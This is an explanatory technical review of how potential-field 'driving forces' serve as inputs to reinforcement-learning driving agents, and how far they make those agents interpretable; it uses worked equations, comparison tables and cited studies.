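# Driving Forces as Inputs to Reinforcement-Learning Driving Agents, and How Far They Make the Agents Explainable

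## How a driving agent is trained and what it is given as input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores in future. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly applied this method to automated driving, mostly in simulators, where crashes are harmless. At each step, the agent receives a state representation, which is a set of numbers that describes the driving scene. A function called the policy, usually a neural network, turns those numbers into an action such as steering or braking.

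Some designers give the agent only a few numbers as input. They compute potential fields, which assign each position on the road a height that is high where the car should not be and low where it should. The agent receives the downhill slope at the car's position as a few signed numbers, called driving forces. One represents the push of the road edge, another that of the lane, and another that of the traffic. A person can read the name, sign and size of each force, so their designers often call such agents interpretable or explainable. To judge that claim, one needs to know how the agents learn and what other inputs they might have received.

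### The decision process

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

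For a car, this holds only if the state contains everything that matters, which is rare. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish the physical state (positions, orientations and their rates of change) from hidden variables such as another driver's intentions. When an agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable and the agent's input is strictly an observation, though driving papers tend to call that a "state" too.

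The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards with each later one shrunk by a further factor of γ. The action value belongs to a state and an action together. It is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s,a\right]$$

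Three training algorithms recur in this literature. The deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate each available action's value and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it suits small sets of actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy alongside a value estimate, reuses stored experience, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. Li and colleagues describe PPO and SAC as the dominant choices in recent motion-planning work.

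### One second on a simulated highway

Highway-env, a small open-source simulator, makes a single step easy to follow. In its default task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the agent drives on four lanes among 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds and makes one decision a second. The default input is 25 numbers describing five vehicles, the agent's own first. Each vehicle has five numbers: whether it exists, its two position coordinates and its two velocity components.

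Suppose the agent is in the rightmost lane at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a car that is 5 m/s slower. In an example on the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, the simulator divides distances by 100 m and speeds by 20 m/s. On that scale, with positions and speeds relative to the agent's, the slower car's row is 1, 0.20, 0, −0.25, 0. A DQN takes all 25 numbers and outputs a value for each of five actions: changing lane left, changing lane right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. Farama Foundation documentation describes these as meta-actions, which only change a target lane or a target speed. If changing lane left has the highest value, the lane to the left becomes the target, and ordinary controllers steer the car towards it while the simulator advances by 15 small frames.

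The agent then receives a reward. A collision subtracts 1, full speed adds 0.4 (falling linearly to 0 at 20 m/s), and the rightmost lane adds 0.1, with less for each lane further left. Before the simulator rescales the total, holding 25 m/s one lane to the left gives about 0.27, while staying behind the slower car at 20 m/s gives 0.10. The new positions and speeds become the next state, and the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state together as one transition.

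Learning works on these stored transitions. For each one, DQN forms a target from the reward and the best action value in the next state,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

and shifts the network's estimate towards it. With a reward of 0.27, γ at 0.99 and a best next value of 10, the target is 10.17. If the network had estimated 9 for that lane change, the update raises the estimate a little. Repeated over a great many transitions, this is the whole of the training. Nobody writes a rule about overtaking.

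The same loop runs in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), which simulates traffic flow on road networks, and in CARLA (Car Learning to Act), a 3D simulator that also renders camera and lidar data. Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018) used SUMO in *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, they converted SUMO's vehicle and lane data into their own state representation, a DQN chose one of five manoeuvres, and they computed the reward from the old state, the action and the new state.

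### From pictures to named quantities

These agents differ most in their input. Camera images are at one end of the range. They contain nearly everything a driver would see, but no single pixel value can be interpreted on its own. A pixel of brightness 0.4 may belong to a truck or to its shadow.

Bird's-eye-view images remove some of that. *Efficient Learning of Urban Driving Policies Using Bird's-Eye-View State Representations* (Trumpp, Büchner and colleagues, 2023) draws the scene from above in six layers: the map, the planned route, the traffic lights, the agent's car, other vehicles and pedestrians. A person can see from the layers where everyone is. A single image doesn't show speed, so the designer must either stack several past frames or give the network a memory. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar view for off-road driving, with the ground sorted into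 drivable, semi-drivable, non-drivable and unknown, and supplies the car's own speed and steering as separate numbers. An occupancy grid is a coarser version in which each cell covers several metres and records whether a vehicle is there and how it moves.

Image-based networks first compress the image into a learned latent code, a few hundred numbers from which later layers choose the action. The numbers have no labels and take on whatever meaning helps raise the reward during training, so an input can be small and still be hard for a person to interpret.

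Vehicle lists describe nearby vehicles by measured quantities. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the distance, direction, speed and heading of the six nearest neighbours within 200 m (front, rear, and the front and rear on either side). Adding the agent's own speed and heading makes 6 × 4 + 2 = 26 numbers, or 29 with the three added when the task has a destination and traffic lights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also uses 29 numbers, but quite different ones. It takes five for each of five vehicles, including the agent's own, and adds the agent's current lane, target lane, desired speed and a flag for being close to the line between lanes. The agent reads all vehicle states directly from CARLA, without radar or lidar, so it never receives a wrong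 distance.

A scene can also be represented as a graph, with vehicles and lane segments as nodes and relations such as "ahead of" or "next to" as links. Wolf and colleagues start with such a graph but convert it to a relational grid, because a graph grows with the number of vehicles. The grid has a row for each lane and a column for each vehicle position, up to two ahead and one behind. Each cell holds gaps, relative speeds and lane data. They call this grid a compact semantic state.

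Affordances, which go further still, are named quantities that bear directly on what the car may do next, such as the distance to the car ahead. *MTA-RL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate nine of them from cameras and lidar: the offset and angle to the lane centre, the distances to the vehicle, traffic light, stop sign and pedestrian ahead, and three yes-or-no flags for a red light, a stop sign and an imminent hazard. A separate SAC agent receives these nine values and three numbers about the car itself, but not the image. This makes the input easy to read, but a clearly labelled distance can still be wrong because another network estimated it.

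Forces belong at this end of the range. Unlike an affordance, each force already combines several measurements into a push or a pull. Few researchers use them. Li and colleagues' survey of input design covers risk potential fields in a single sentence, as one way to supply driving-cost information.

| Input | Example | Numbers per step | What a person can read in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Chen and colleagues, one colour image of 704 × 160, before their first network reduces it to affordances | 337,920 | The scene as a picture; speed only by comparing frames |
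| Bird's-eye view | Trumpp and colleagues, six layers of 128 × 128 | 98,304 | Who is where, and the route |
| Bird's-eye view | Steinecker and colleagues, 60 m square in 25 cm cells, five layers | 288,000, plus 168 others | Where the ground is passable |
| Occupancy grid | Farama Foundation, 11 × 11 cells with seven features | 847 | Rough positions and speeds |
| Learned latent code | Trumpp and colleagues; Steinecker and colleagues | 256; 512 | Nothing directly |
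| Flattened graph | Wolf and colleagues, 20 cells | On the order of 100 | Gaps and relative speeds, lane by lane |
| Vehicle list | Hu and colleagues; Yan and colleagues | 26 to 29; 29 | Each neighbour's position and motion |
| Affordances | Chen and colleagues | 12 | Each number by its name |
| Forces | One per source of push or pull | A few | Direction and strength of each push |

### Why designers want few inputs

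The first reason to give the agent a small set of selected inputs is faster learning, though the evidence for this is limited. Li and colleagues warn that an overly large or weakly structured input can make training slow or unstable, and they consider a handful of physical quantities sufficient for car following and lane keeping. Wolf and colleagues used selected features, so they could drop the convolutional layers that image networks need to find features. But an agent can also learn from images with relatively little experience. Trumpp and colleagues trained one on bird's-eye images for only one million steps and report less than one infraction per kilometre, though it controlled only throttle and brake while a conventional controller steered. Chen and colleagues credit their compact state with better sample efficiency, but the ablations they summarize vary the sensors and the reward,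 so they don't isolate the effect of having twelve inputs.

A standard network has a fixed number of input slots, but the number of vehicles in traffic varies, so every vehicle list needs a convention for empty slots. Highway-env fills unused rows with zeros and marks them with the presence number. Yan and colleagues use virtual vehicles instead. If nobody is ahead, the state contains a virtual vehicle at the limit of the perception range, travelling at the maximum speed, and if nobody is behind, it contains a stationary one equally far back. This works well for the network but could mislead a person who doesn't know that a row may describe a car that does not exist. Lists also leave out any vehicles beyond the number of slots. Images avoid the fixed-size problem because extra cars fill more pixels, and a total force avoids it because the contributions of any number of cars add up to one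 value.

The third attraction is transfer between roads. Wolf and colleagues designed their grid to be independent of road geometry because distances relative to a lane mean the same on a straight road and a bend. Chen and colleagues trained in one CARLA town and tested in towns new to the agent, where they report up to 9.0% more of the route completed and up to 83.7% more distance per violation than competing methods. But Steinecker and colleagues trained an agent with almost 300,000 inputs in a bare simulator and transferred it to two real vehicles, which covered 17.3 km of a test track without human intervention. Their perception system produced the same four ground classes that the simulator had used. Agents seem to transfer when their input leaves out appearance, even if that input is large.

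The remaining reason is readability, and the case for force-based agents depends most on it. An engineer can check an input such as "distance to pedestrian: 6 m" against a recording, which nobody can do with the 200th entry of a latent code.

### Three things a person might want explained

If a passenger asks why the agent on the highway just moved left, they could mean any of three things.

One question is what information the agent received. The answer is the list of inputs, which includes a car 20 m ahead travelling 5 m/s slower and the rows for the other vehicles. When the inputs are named, anyone can give this answer and notice if a row is wrong or a relevant motorcycle is missing.

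The list of inputs does not show how the agent turned them into a lane change. The slow car may have caused it, or the network may have relied on an accidental pattern in the other rows, and the list would be the same in both cases. The policy of Chen and colleagues receives only twelve numbers, but it computes the steering command from them through two hidden layers of 256 units each, with roughly 70,000 adjustable weights.

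The third is why training produced a policy that behaves this way. The answer lies in the reward and the experience the agent collected. In the highway task, the agent earns a reward of 0.27 a second in the passing lane and 0.10 in the queue, so an agent that learns at all will learn to overtake when it can do so without a crash. The discount factor, γ, also changes how the car behaves in traffic, even though the agent's inputs stay the same. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Steinecker and colleagues set γ to 1 to discourage hasty and aggressive driving.

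## How potential fields turn a road scene into forces

The idea of driving forces comes from robotics. Until the mid-1980s, avoiding collisions was mostly the job of a planning program, which worked out a safe path and passed it to the motor controller. Planning was far slower than the robot's reactions. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed that the fast controller should avoid obstacles by itself. He imagined a robot arm moving in a field of forces, in which the target attracts the arm and every obstacle repels it. In his demonstration, an industrial arm with a vision system avoided moving obstacles in real time.

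### From a height to a push

In mathematical terms, the force F is the negative gradient of the potential U,

$$F=-\nabla U=\left(-\frac{\partial U}{\partial x},\,-\frac{\partial U}{\partial y}\right)$$

To get it, one takes the slope of U in each direction and reverses the sign. The steeper the ground, the stronger the push.

Khatib's target is the bottom of a bowl. Its height is ½k times the squared distance to the target, so the pull is k times the distance. His obstacle potential is a wall that becomes infinitely high at the obstacle's surface and vanishes at a chosen limit distance ρ₀:

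$$U=\tfrac12\,\eta\left(\frac1\rho-\frac1{\rho_0}\right)^2 \quad\text{for }\rho\le\rho_0,\qquad U=0\ \text{ beyond}$$

Here ρ is the shortest distance to the obstacle and η sets the strength. Differentiating the potential gives a force of η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ² away from the obstacle. With η = 1 and a limit ρ₀ of 2 m, the force is 0.5 at 1 m and 6 at 0.5 m. For several obstacles, Khatib added the potentials, so the forces add too.

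Unlike a robot in a workshop, a car on a highway has no target point to reach, only a direction and a preferred speed, and its lanes matter even when they are empty. By 1999, engineers had adapted potential fields to driver assistance, with a field that marked the regions between lanes as dangerous and a controller that kept the car out of them. Later work most often cites the version in *Artificial Potential Functions for Highway Driving with Collision Avoidance*, by Wolf and Burdick (2008), which builds the highway field as a sum of separate functions for staying on the road, keeping to a lane, holding a preferred speed, and avoiding or passing other vehicles. Because each function represents one thing a driver cares about, its slope can be named.

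### Five forces in one scene

The following scene is invented, and its formulas are simple illustrations, not Wolf and Burdick's own. A road has three lanes, each 3.5 m wide. The agent's car is in the middle lane, 0.5 m left of the lane's centre, and travels at 28 m/s with a target speed of 30 m/s. Another car is 40 m directly ahead, travelling at 22 m/s.

The road is 10.5 m wide, and the car's midpoint is 4.75 m from the left edge and 5.75 m from the right. Each edge has a potential of η/d, where d is the midpoint's distance from that edge, and the slope of this potential gives a push of η/d². With η = 1, the left edge pushes the car right with a force of 0.044 and the right edge pushes it left with 0.030. The net force is 0.014 to the right.

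The lane's potential is ½ke², where e is the car's offset from the lane's centre. The slope of this potential gives a force of ke towards the centre, so when k = 1, a car 0.5 to the left of the centre is pushed to the right with a force of 0.5.

The potential field represents the car ahead as a round hill with a Gaussian profile, A·exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the top. If the height A is 1 and the length scale σ is 20 m, the hill's height at r = 40 m is e⁻² = 0.135. The slope there is 0.135 × 40/20² = 0.0135, and the force points backward. The force has no sideways part because one car is directly behind the other.

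The last term is the relative speed deficit, (30 − 28)/30 = 0.067 forward. It depends on speed, not position, so it isn't the slope of any hill on the road. The table still shows it as a downhill slope by making speed the horizontal axis.

| Force | Potential | Formula for the force | Value in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edges, sideways | η/d to the left edge plus η/d to the right edge | η/4.75² − η/5.75² | 0.014 to the right |
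| Lane, sideways | ½ke² | ke | 0.5 to the right |
| Car ahead, lengthwise | A·exp(−r²/2σ²) | A(40/σ²)·exp(−40²/2σ²) | 0.0135 backward |
| Car ahead, sideways | The same hill | Zero when the cars are in line | 0 |
| Speed | (target − speed)²/(2 × target) | (target − speed)/target | 0.067 forward |

A person can check the sign of each force at a glance, but the sizes are harder to interpret. The lane force is 37 times the push from the car ahead. That ratio comes from setting both k and A to 1, and it doesn't mean that being half a metre off centre is 37 times as urgent as closing on a slower car at 6 m/s. To interpret a force, a reader also needs to know its coefficients or to have seen enough typical values to know what counts as large.

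### Who chooses the coefficients

Height coefficients such as η, k and A set how much weight each concern gets relative to the others. Length scales such as σ and ρ₀ set how far away a concern starts to matter. Only the target speed could come from a passenger or a speed limit, and the designer chooses the other values.

If the sum of the forces controlled the car directly, the car would speed up towards the slower one ahead, because the total lengthwise force is 0.067 − 0.0135, or about 0.053 forward. It would not brake later either, because the hill's strongest push, 0.030 at a distance of 20 m, is less than the pull of the speed term at 28 m/s. For the car to settle behind the other at 22 m/s, the repulsion has to balance a speed deficit of 8/30, or 0.267, which requires a hill height A of at least 8.8. The forces balance at a distance of 23 m with a height of 9, and at 40 m with a height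 of 20. Choosing A therefore also sets the following distance, which isn't obvious from the parameter itself.

The force also depends on the shape of the potential. A Gaussian hill is flat at the top, so its force weakens again within 20 m of the obstacle, and at 5.6 m it is the same 0.0135 as at 40 m. Khatib's wall has no flat top, but close to an obstacle it produces forces larger than any motor or brake could supply.

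In published work, designers usually find the coefficients by trial. In *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024) set the repulsion constant "empirically" to 400 for road lines and 1,000 for vehicles and pedestrians, and the attraction constant to 0.75. They use the word "force" for the heights that they add up to make the field, so a paper's "force" may be a height rather than a slope. In *The Oskillator*, a master's thesis on a highway driving algorithm inspired by Wolf and Burdick, Larsson (2019) remarks that their functions and parameters suit the application but lack formal justification. Khatib was a little more principled about the limit distance, which he tied to the robot's speed and its ability to slow down.

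### Fields that include mass, speed and the driver

The hill in the scene would look the same whether the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a loaded truck, and whether it was pulling away or standing still. Wang and colleagues (2016) made a broader criticism of safety models based on relative speed and distance, which they said describe poorly how drivers, vehicles and the road affect one another. The driving safety field, a concept from the 2010s, has three parts: a potential field around stationary objects, a kinetic field around moving objects, and a behaviour field for drivers. *Research on a driving risk model for urban tunnel* calculates the behaviour field by multiplying the vehicle's kinetic field by a risk factor for its driver, which covers physical and mental condition, cognition, skill and traffic violations. A factor of 1.2 would make the behaviour field 20% stronger than the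 kinetic field everywhere. An automated car would rarely know this factor for other drivers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, give a detailed formula for the kinetic part. The field strength that vehicle A produces at vehicle B is

$$E_{AB}=T_A\,m_A\left(1.566\times10^{-14}\,v_A^{6.687}+0.3345\right)\frac{\lambda\,g(a_A)}{|k'_{AB}|}$$

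where m is mass, v is speed, g is an exponential factor for acceleration, and k′ is a distance that shrinks lengthwise as A goes faster, so that the field stretches along the road. T corrects for the fact that following a heavy vehicle is not riskier in strict proportion to its weight. With speeds in km/h, the bracket is 0.33 at a standstill, 0.42 at 80, 0.71 at 100 and 1.59 at 120. The steep exponent has no obvious physical meaning, and several other coefficients stay open in the formula. Chen and colleagues take some of their values from earlier work.

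Chen and colleagues calculate each force by multiplying the field strength by the receiving car's mass and by factors for the two vehicles' relative motion, much as the force on a charge is the charge times the electric field. They don't take a gradient. They then add up the sizes of the forces from all surrounding vehicles, ignoring direction. Two trucks, one on each side, therefore double the total, although their forces would cancel in a vector sum. The total is a good measure of danger but a poor guide to steering, so they use it to lower the agent's reward and keep the agent's input as a list of vehicles.

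Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the arrangement around. Their driver's risk field is attached to the driver's own car and spreads along the path the car will take if the steering stays as it is. It represents where the driver believes the car might end up:

$$z=a(s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{q^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad a(s)=p\,(s-v\,t_{la})^2,\qquad \sigma=(m+k_i|\delta|)\,s+c$$

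Here s is the distance along the predicted path, q the sideways distance from it, v the speed, t_la the look-ahead time and δ the steering angle. The coefficient p sets the field's height, c its width at the car (a quarter of the car's width), and m how fast it widens with distance. The two values of k widen the field further in bends, one on the inside and one on the outside. If the inside value is smaller, the model cuts corners. In the invented scene, a look-ahead of 3 s would make the field 84 m long, and its height at the slower car would be 27% of the maximum.

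Each object in the scene has a cost that reflects how dangerous it would be to hit. The model multiplies cost by field at every point of a grid and adds up the products to get one number, the perceived risk. The simulated driver aims for a desired speed and keeps the risk below a threshold. Like human drivers, the model lets the car wander as long as the risk stays low, whereas the lane valley pushes the car as soon as it is a centimetre off centre. Kolekar and colleagues fitted the parameters to only twenty simulator runs by one 25-year-old man, but the model's trends agreed with published studies of other drivers in seven situations, including curves, different lane widths, overtaking and oncoming traffic. As an input, though, the perceived risk would have no direction, so an agent could not tell from it which way to steer.

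### What goes wrong when the field drives

The best-known weakness of potential fields, which Khatib already knew about, is that the summed field in a cluttered space can have local minima, or hollows away from the target. A robot that only goes downhill stops in the first one it enters. Koren and Borenstein (1991) give the example of a U-shaped obstacle in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*. Their remedy was to detect the trap and call a global planner for a new path, though Khatib had hoped to rely less on global planning.

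A car can also get stuck in a hollow of the field on the highway. With a hill of height 20, the car in the invented scene settles 40 m behind the slower one at 22 m/s. The forces on it balance there, with no sideways push to start an overtaking manoeuvre, so it stays behind the slower car even if the lane to the left is empty for a kilometre. Wolf and Burdick dealt with this by shaping the field behind each vehicle so that the slope leads the car to slow down or pass, depending on speeds and surrounding traffic. Larsson considers such a hollow acceptable on a highway, since a car stuck in one still moves with the flow. He is right about safety, but the trip may take longer.

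*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* uses harmonic functions to remove local minima, even in cluttered environments. A harmonic function's value at any point is the average of the values around it, so it cannot have a local minimum in open space. But the method assumes a known environment, and traffic changes every second.

Koren and Borenstein found that adding the pushes can turn a robot away from a doorway, because the repulsions from the two posts combine into one force pointing straight back from the opening. An empty lane between two trucks could have the same effect. Larsson therefore combines his force components with minimum and maximum operations instead of adding them. In his algorithm, a single car in the way is as much of an obstruction as three. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous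 Driving Using Rational Criteria*, object that simple potential fields treat all sides of a vehicle as equally risky when the front is the most dangerous, and that they transfer poorly between scenarios.

The other classic failure is oscillation, which the lane valley can cause. If the lane force sets the sideways acceleration directly, with k = 1 per second squared, the car behaves like a weight on a spring. If it starts 0.5 m left of centre, it swings to 0.5 m right and back every 6.3 seconds, or 176 m of road, and never stops. The force is zero at the centre, but the car is still moving sideways at half a metre a second, so it overshoots. The standard remedy is damping, a force that opposes the sideways speed. Khatib included such a term for his robot arm. Larsson calculates the damping needed to prevent overshoot, but it makes lane changes very slow.

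Damping does not help if the response comes too late. Koren and Borenstein ran their experiments on CARMEL, a robot of about 125 kg with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, and used obstacle pushes that fall with the square of distance. For travel down a corridor they derived the stability condition

$$L^3>4\,W^2\,V\,(T+\tau)\,f$$

where L measures the room in the corridor, W is the robot's width, V its speed, T the interval between sensor updates, τ the lag of the steering motor, and f the ratio of repulsion to attraction. Doubling the speed requires 26% more room. In a wide corridor, CARMEL adjusted smoothly where the left wall jutted out. In a narrow one, the same step in the wall set off growing swings that ended in a collision.

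The condition also explains why tuning is awkward. A lower f makes the motion more stable, but f has to be high enough for the robot to avoid obstacles ahead. Koren and Borenstein found the minimum, f = 0.8, by driving CARMEL at full speed straight at a small obstacle and adjusting the ratio until the robot only just got round it. In a tight enough space, no value satisfies both requirements. The two researchers abandoned potential fields and developed another method, warning that the problem does not show up in simulations or with slow robots. More than thirty years later, Chen and colleagues (2024) still object that a car that follows the valley of a risk field may dither and drive inefficiently.

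### What changes when an agent receives the forces

In all these failures, a fixed rule turns the forces into motion, usually by adding them up and moving in the direction of the sum. A learning agent can instead receive the same forces as separate inputs and learn how to use them, which affects each failure differently.

Local minima are much less of a problem when the agent receives the forces as separate inputs. Behind the slower car, the lengthwise forces sum to zero, but the agent still receives 0.267 forward from the speed term and 0.267 backward from the car ahead. That pair is a clear sign of being stuck in a queue, and a policy can learn to change lane when it occurs. The field's slope depends only on the present position, whereas training rewards the agent for what happens over the following seconds, so moving briefly uphill across the lane line can increase its total reward. However,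 the five forces may not show whether the next lane is free.

Using the forces as network inputs also changes how they need to be tuned. If a designer sets the height of the hill to 1 when it should have been 20, the network can multiply that input by 20 in its first layer, so the error may only slow learning. A wrong length scale, σ, is harder to correct. A hill with height 1 and σ = 20 m exerts a force of less than a millionth at 100 m, so in practice the agent gets no information about a car at that distance, however long it trains.

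Oscillation is the failure a learning agent is least certain to escape. Damping depends on sideways speed, which none of the five forces includes. The lane force, for example, is 0.5 to the right whether the car is drifting towards the centre or away from it. The agent therefore needs sideways speed as an extra input, or a memory of earlier forces so that it can estimate that speed. Real cars also have delays like the one that disrupted CARMEL, and an agent trained in a simulator without them has had no chance to learn to cope with them.

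A designer who hands the forces to a neural network also gives up knowing exactly how they combine. When the rule is a sum, anyone with the five numbers can work out the total push by hand, and an engineer can sometimes prove things about the result. Larsson proved that his car never starts a lane change into another vehicle's lane at an unsafe distance, and his proof depends on knowing the exact rule for combining the forces.

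## Forces as the inputs of a learning agent

Researchers add potential fields to driving programs through the state representation, the reward, a safety check on the chosen action, or a planner's cost map. The forces are inputs to the agent only when the field is in the state representation. In that case, a person can look up what forces the policy received when it acted.

### Four places for a field

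A field in the reward usually affects the agent only during training. *Hybrid Differential Reward* (2025), a method for cooperating cars, reverses the usual field so that the potential is highest at the target. A lane change earns a high reward if it takes the car to a higher potential and little if it takes the car to a lower one. Chen and colleagues (2024) also use their field, which is based on mass and speed, in the reward, as a penalty. Once training ends, the policy runs without the field. It may have learned to keep clear of trucks because of the field, but the force from a truck is not among its inputs.

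A safety check uses the field after the policy has chosen an action. The check in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates the risk at each of a series of points as the highest field value that any of six surrounding vehicles produces there. It then averages these values, giving more weight to points near the car. The average can explain why the check overruled an action, but not why the policy proposed it. The idea goes back at least to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving* (2016), which pairs a learning agent with a controller that adds up attractive and repulsive forces.

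In a planner, the field determines where the car goes, because the program searches for a path along which the field's value stays low. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) places a Gaussian ridge along each road edge to keep the car on the road, and adds a pull towards the rightmost free lane because the ridges alone would not make it keep right. The planner in *Adaptive Field Effect Planner for Safe Interactive Autonomous Driving on Curved Roads* (2025) can change the strength of the repulsion with vehicle speeds and road conditions, so a reader would need the current coefficient as well as the formula to calculate it.

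### Agents that receive a field

Some designers call the state representation itself interpretable, as Hejase and colleagues do in the title of *Dynamic and Interpretable State Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Automated Driving* (2022). *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites that paper and classifies explanations as post-hoc, worked out for a finished model, or intrinsic, part of the system's design. One of its intrinsic types is "semantic inputs", defined as "interpretable input spaces with dimensions individually interpretable and concrete meaning". A lane force of 0.5 to the right fits that definition well.

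Three other agents take fields as inputs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used a field as input to a highway driving agent (*Tactical driving decisions of unmanned ground vehicles in complex highway environments*). Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used fields for automated cars that share data and decide together (*SPformer*). Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested theirs on small tasks in the video game StarCraft II, so their results apply to driving only by analogy (*Efficient state representation with artificial potential fields for reinforcement learning*).

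| | Wang and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tactical highway driving, including reaching an exit | Two automated cars reach an exit ramp among four human-driven ones | StarCraft II mini-games |
| Input | Positions and velocities, plus collision risk, a potential field and kinematics | A grid of the road with a Gaussian hill for each car's speed | Features extracted with potential fields |
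| Learning method | DQN with a convolutional network | DQN with a transformer | Reinforcement learning with an added field-based reward |
| Simulator | A highway platform with settings from recorded traffic | Flow, a framework for experiments in simulated traffic | PySC2, an interface to the game |
| What the tests vary | Traffic density, risk level and other settings | The network | The method, and its own components |
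| Reported result | "Important potentials" for learning several objectives at once | Better safety and efficiency than other deep reinforcement-learning methods | Better performance than the benchmark methods |

Wang and colleagues start with data from the vehicle's sensors, such as position and velocity, and add the assessments of risk, field and kinematics. A convolutional network, designed mainly for grid data, extracts features from the combined data. The field is therefore one of several inputs, and the DQN could learn to give it almost no weight.

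Han and colleagues describe their input in enough detail to work through. Their main road has three lanes and is 250 m long. They divide it into a grid, with a further row that marks the exit. If each cell is a metre long, that makes 4 × 250 = 1,000 numbers for each car. The grid starts with the car's own position, which is a constant in the cell the car occupies and zero elsewhere. To this they add a hill for its speed:

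$$S_{\text{speed}}(r,c)=I\,v\,\exp\left(-\frac{(r-x)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(c-y)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Here v is the car's speed, x and y give its position, r and c identify the cell, I sets the hill's height, and the two values of σ set how far the hill spreads along and across the road. The third part marks the stretch of road where the car should leave. They then build the same three parts for every other vehicle, multiply them by a common weight, and add them in.

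A hill's height reflects a car's speed rather than the danger it poses. A parked car is a serious hazard on a highway, but it produces no hill, only its position mark. Han and colleagues do not take a slope, so the network receives heights, not forces. They also add everything into a single grid, which often makes it impossible for a person to tell what a cell's value stands for. With I = 1, for example, a car at 20 m/s produces a height of 20 at its centre and 12.1 at a distance of σ along its lane, which is also the height at the centre of a car at 12.1 m/s.

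Han and colleagues had a related worry, that speed, intention and map information would dilute the location information in the grid, so they supplied each car's location again as a separate code. The transformer turns each car's grid into one token, a list of numbers, and adds the location code to it. An extra "policy token" collects information from all the cars, and the network chooses actions from that token alone. Each automated car has nine actions, which combine speeding up, holding speed or slowing down with moving left, staying or moving right.

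Han and colleagues run a small test with six cars, which all start at 10 m/s and can reach 20 m/s. The agents make one decision a second and the exit is 200 m along the road, so the rear automated car makes between 11 and 20 decisions before the exit, unless it slows down. They also leave out communication delay and sensor error, which on a real road would distort every hill in the grid.

Jiang and colleagues use potential fields to encode some of the common sense that people bring to a new environment. Reinforcement-learning agents usually have to learn from scratch in a new environment, even when it resembles one they already know. The method uses the fields both to extract features from the state and to supply an extra reward, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

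The standard way to get such a guarantee is to reward changes in height. If Φ is a potential with high values where the agent should go, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, a route that passes through heights 2, 5 and 3 earns +3 and then −2, a total of 1. Any other route from 2 to 3 also earns 1, because the intermediate heights cancel. With γ below 1, the discounted total still depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps, and if the designer sets the final height to zero, it depends only on the start. The extra reward can therefore guide exploration without changing which policy is best. A field used as part of the state has no such guarantee. If it replaces other inputs and omits something important, the best policy based on it may be worse than the best policy for the task.

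### Claims about explanation

None of these three groups presents the field mainly as an explanation. Wang and colleagues add it to give the vehicle "situational traffic information that is critical for tactical driving". Han and colleagues list two contributions, a framework for joint decisions and a network that extracts the interactions between cars, and judge both by safety, efficiency and learning. Jiang and colleagues want efficient state features. The explanatory claim comes from the general idea of semantic inputs, and a designer who wants to make it has to choose inputs that meet the definition. A few separate forces would meet it, but not a thousand cells that each mix speed, position and intention.

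Larsson's highway algorithm comes closer to readable forces than any of them. It has a Lane Component that centres the car and a Pass Component that moves the car to another lane when it is behind a slower vehicle. These and other components set the car's acceleration at each moment. But an engineer can trace a lane change back to the Pass Component because the algorithm contains no learned policy.

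*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) claims interpretability for an agent without readable inputs. The agent reduces sensor data to a latent code, and a decoder turns that code into a semantic mask, a labelled picture of the scene that shows a person what the code retains about the surroundings. The paper calls this a significant advantage in interpretability over baseline agents, which have no latent code to decode. A force needs no decoder because it is a number that already has a name. Both the mask and the force show only how the scene is described to the agent.

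### Changing behaviour by changing the inputs

If engineers know what each force means, perhaps they can alter one to change a trained agent's driving style without retraining the agent.

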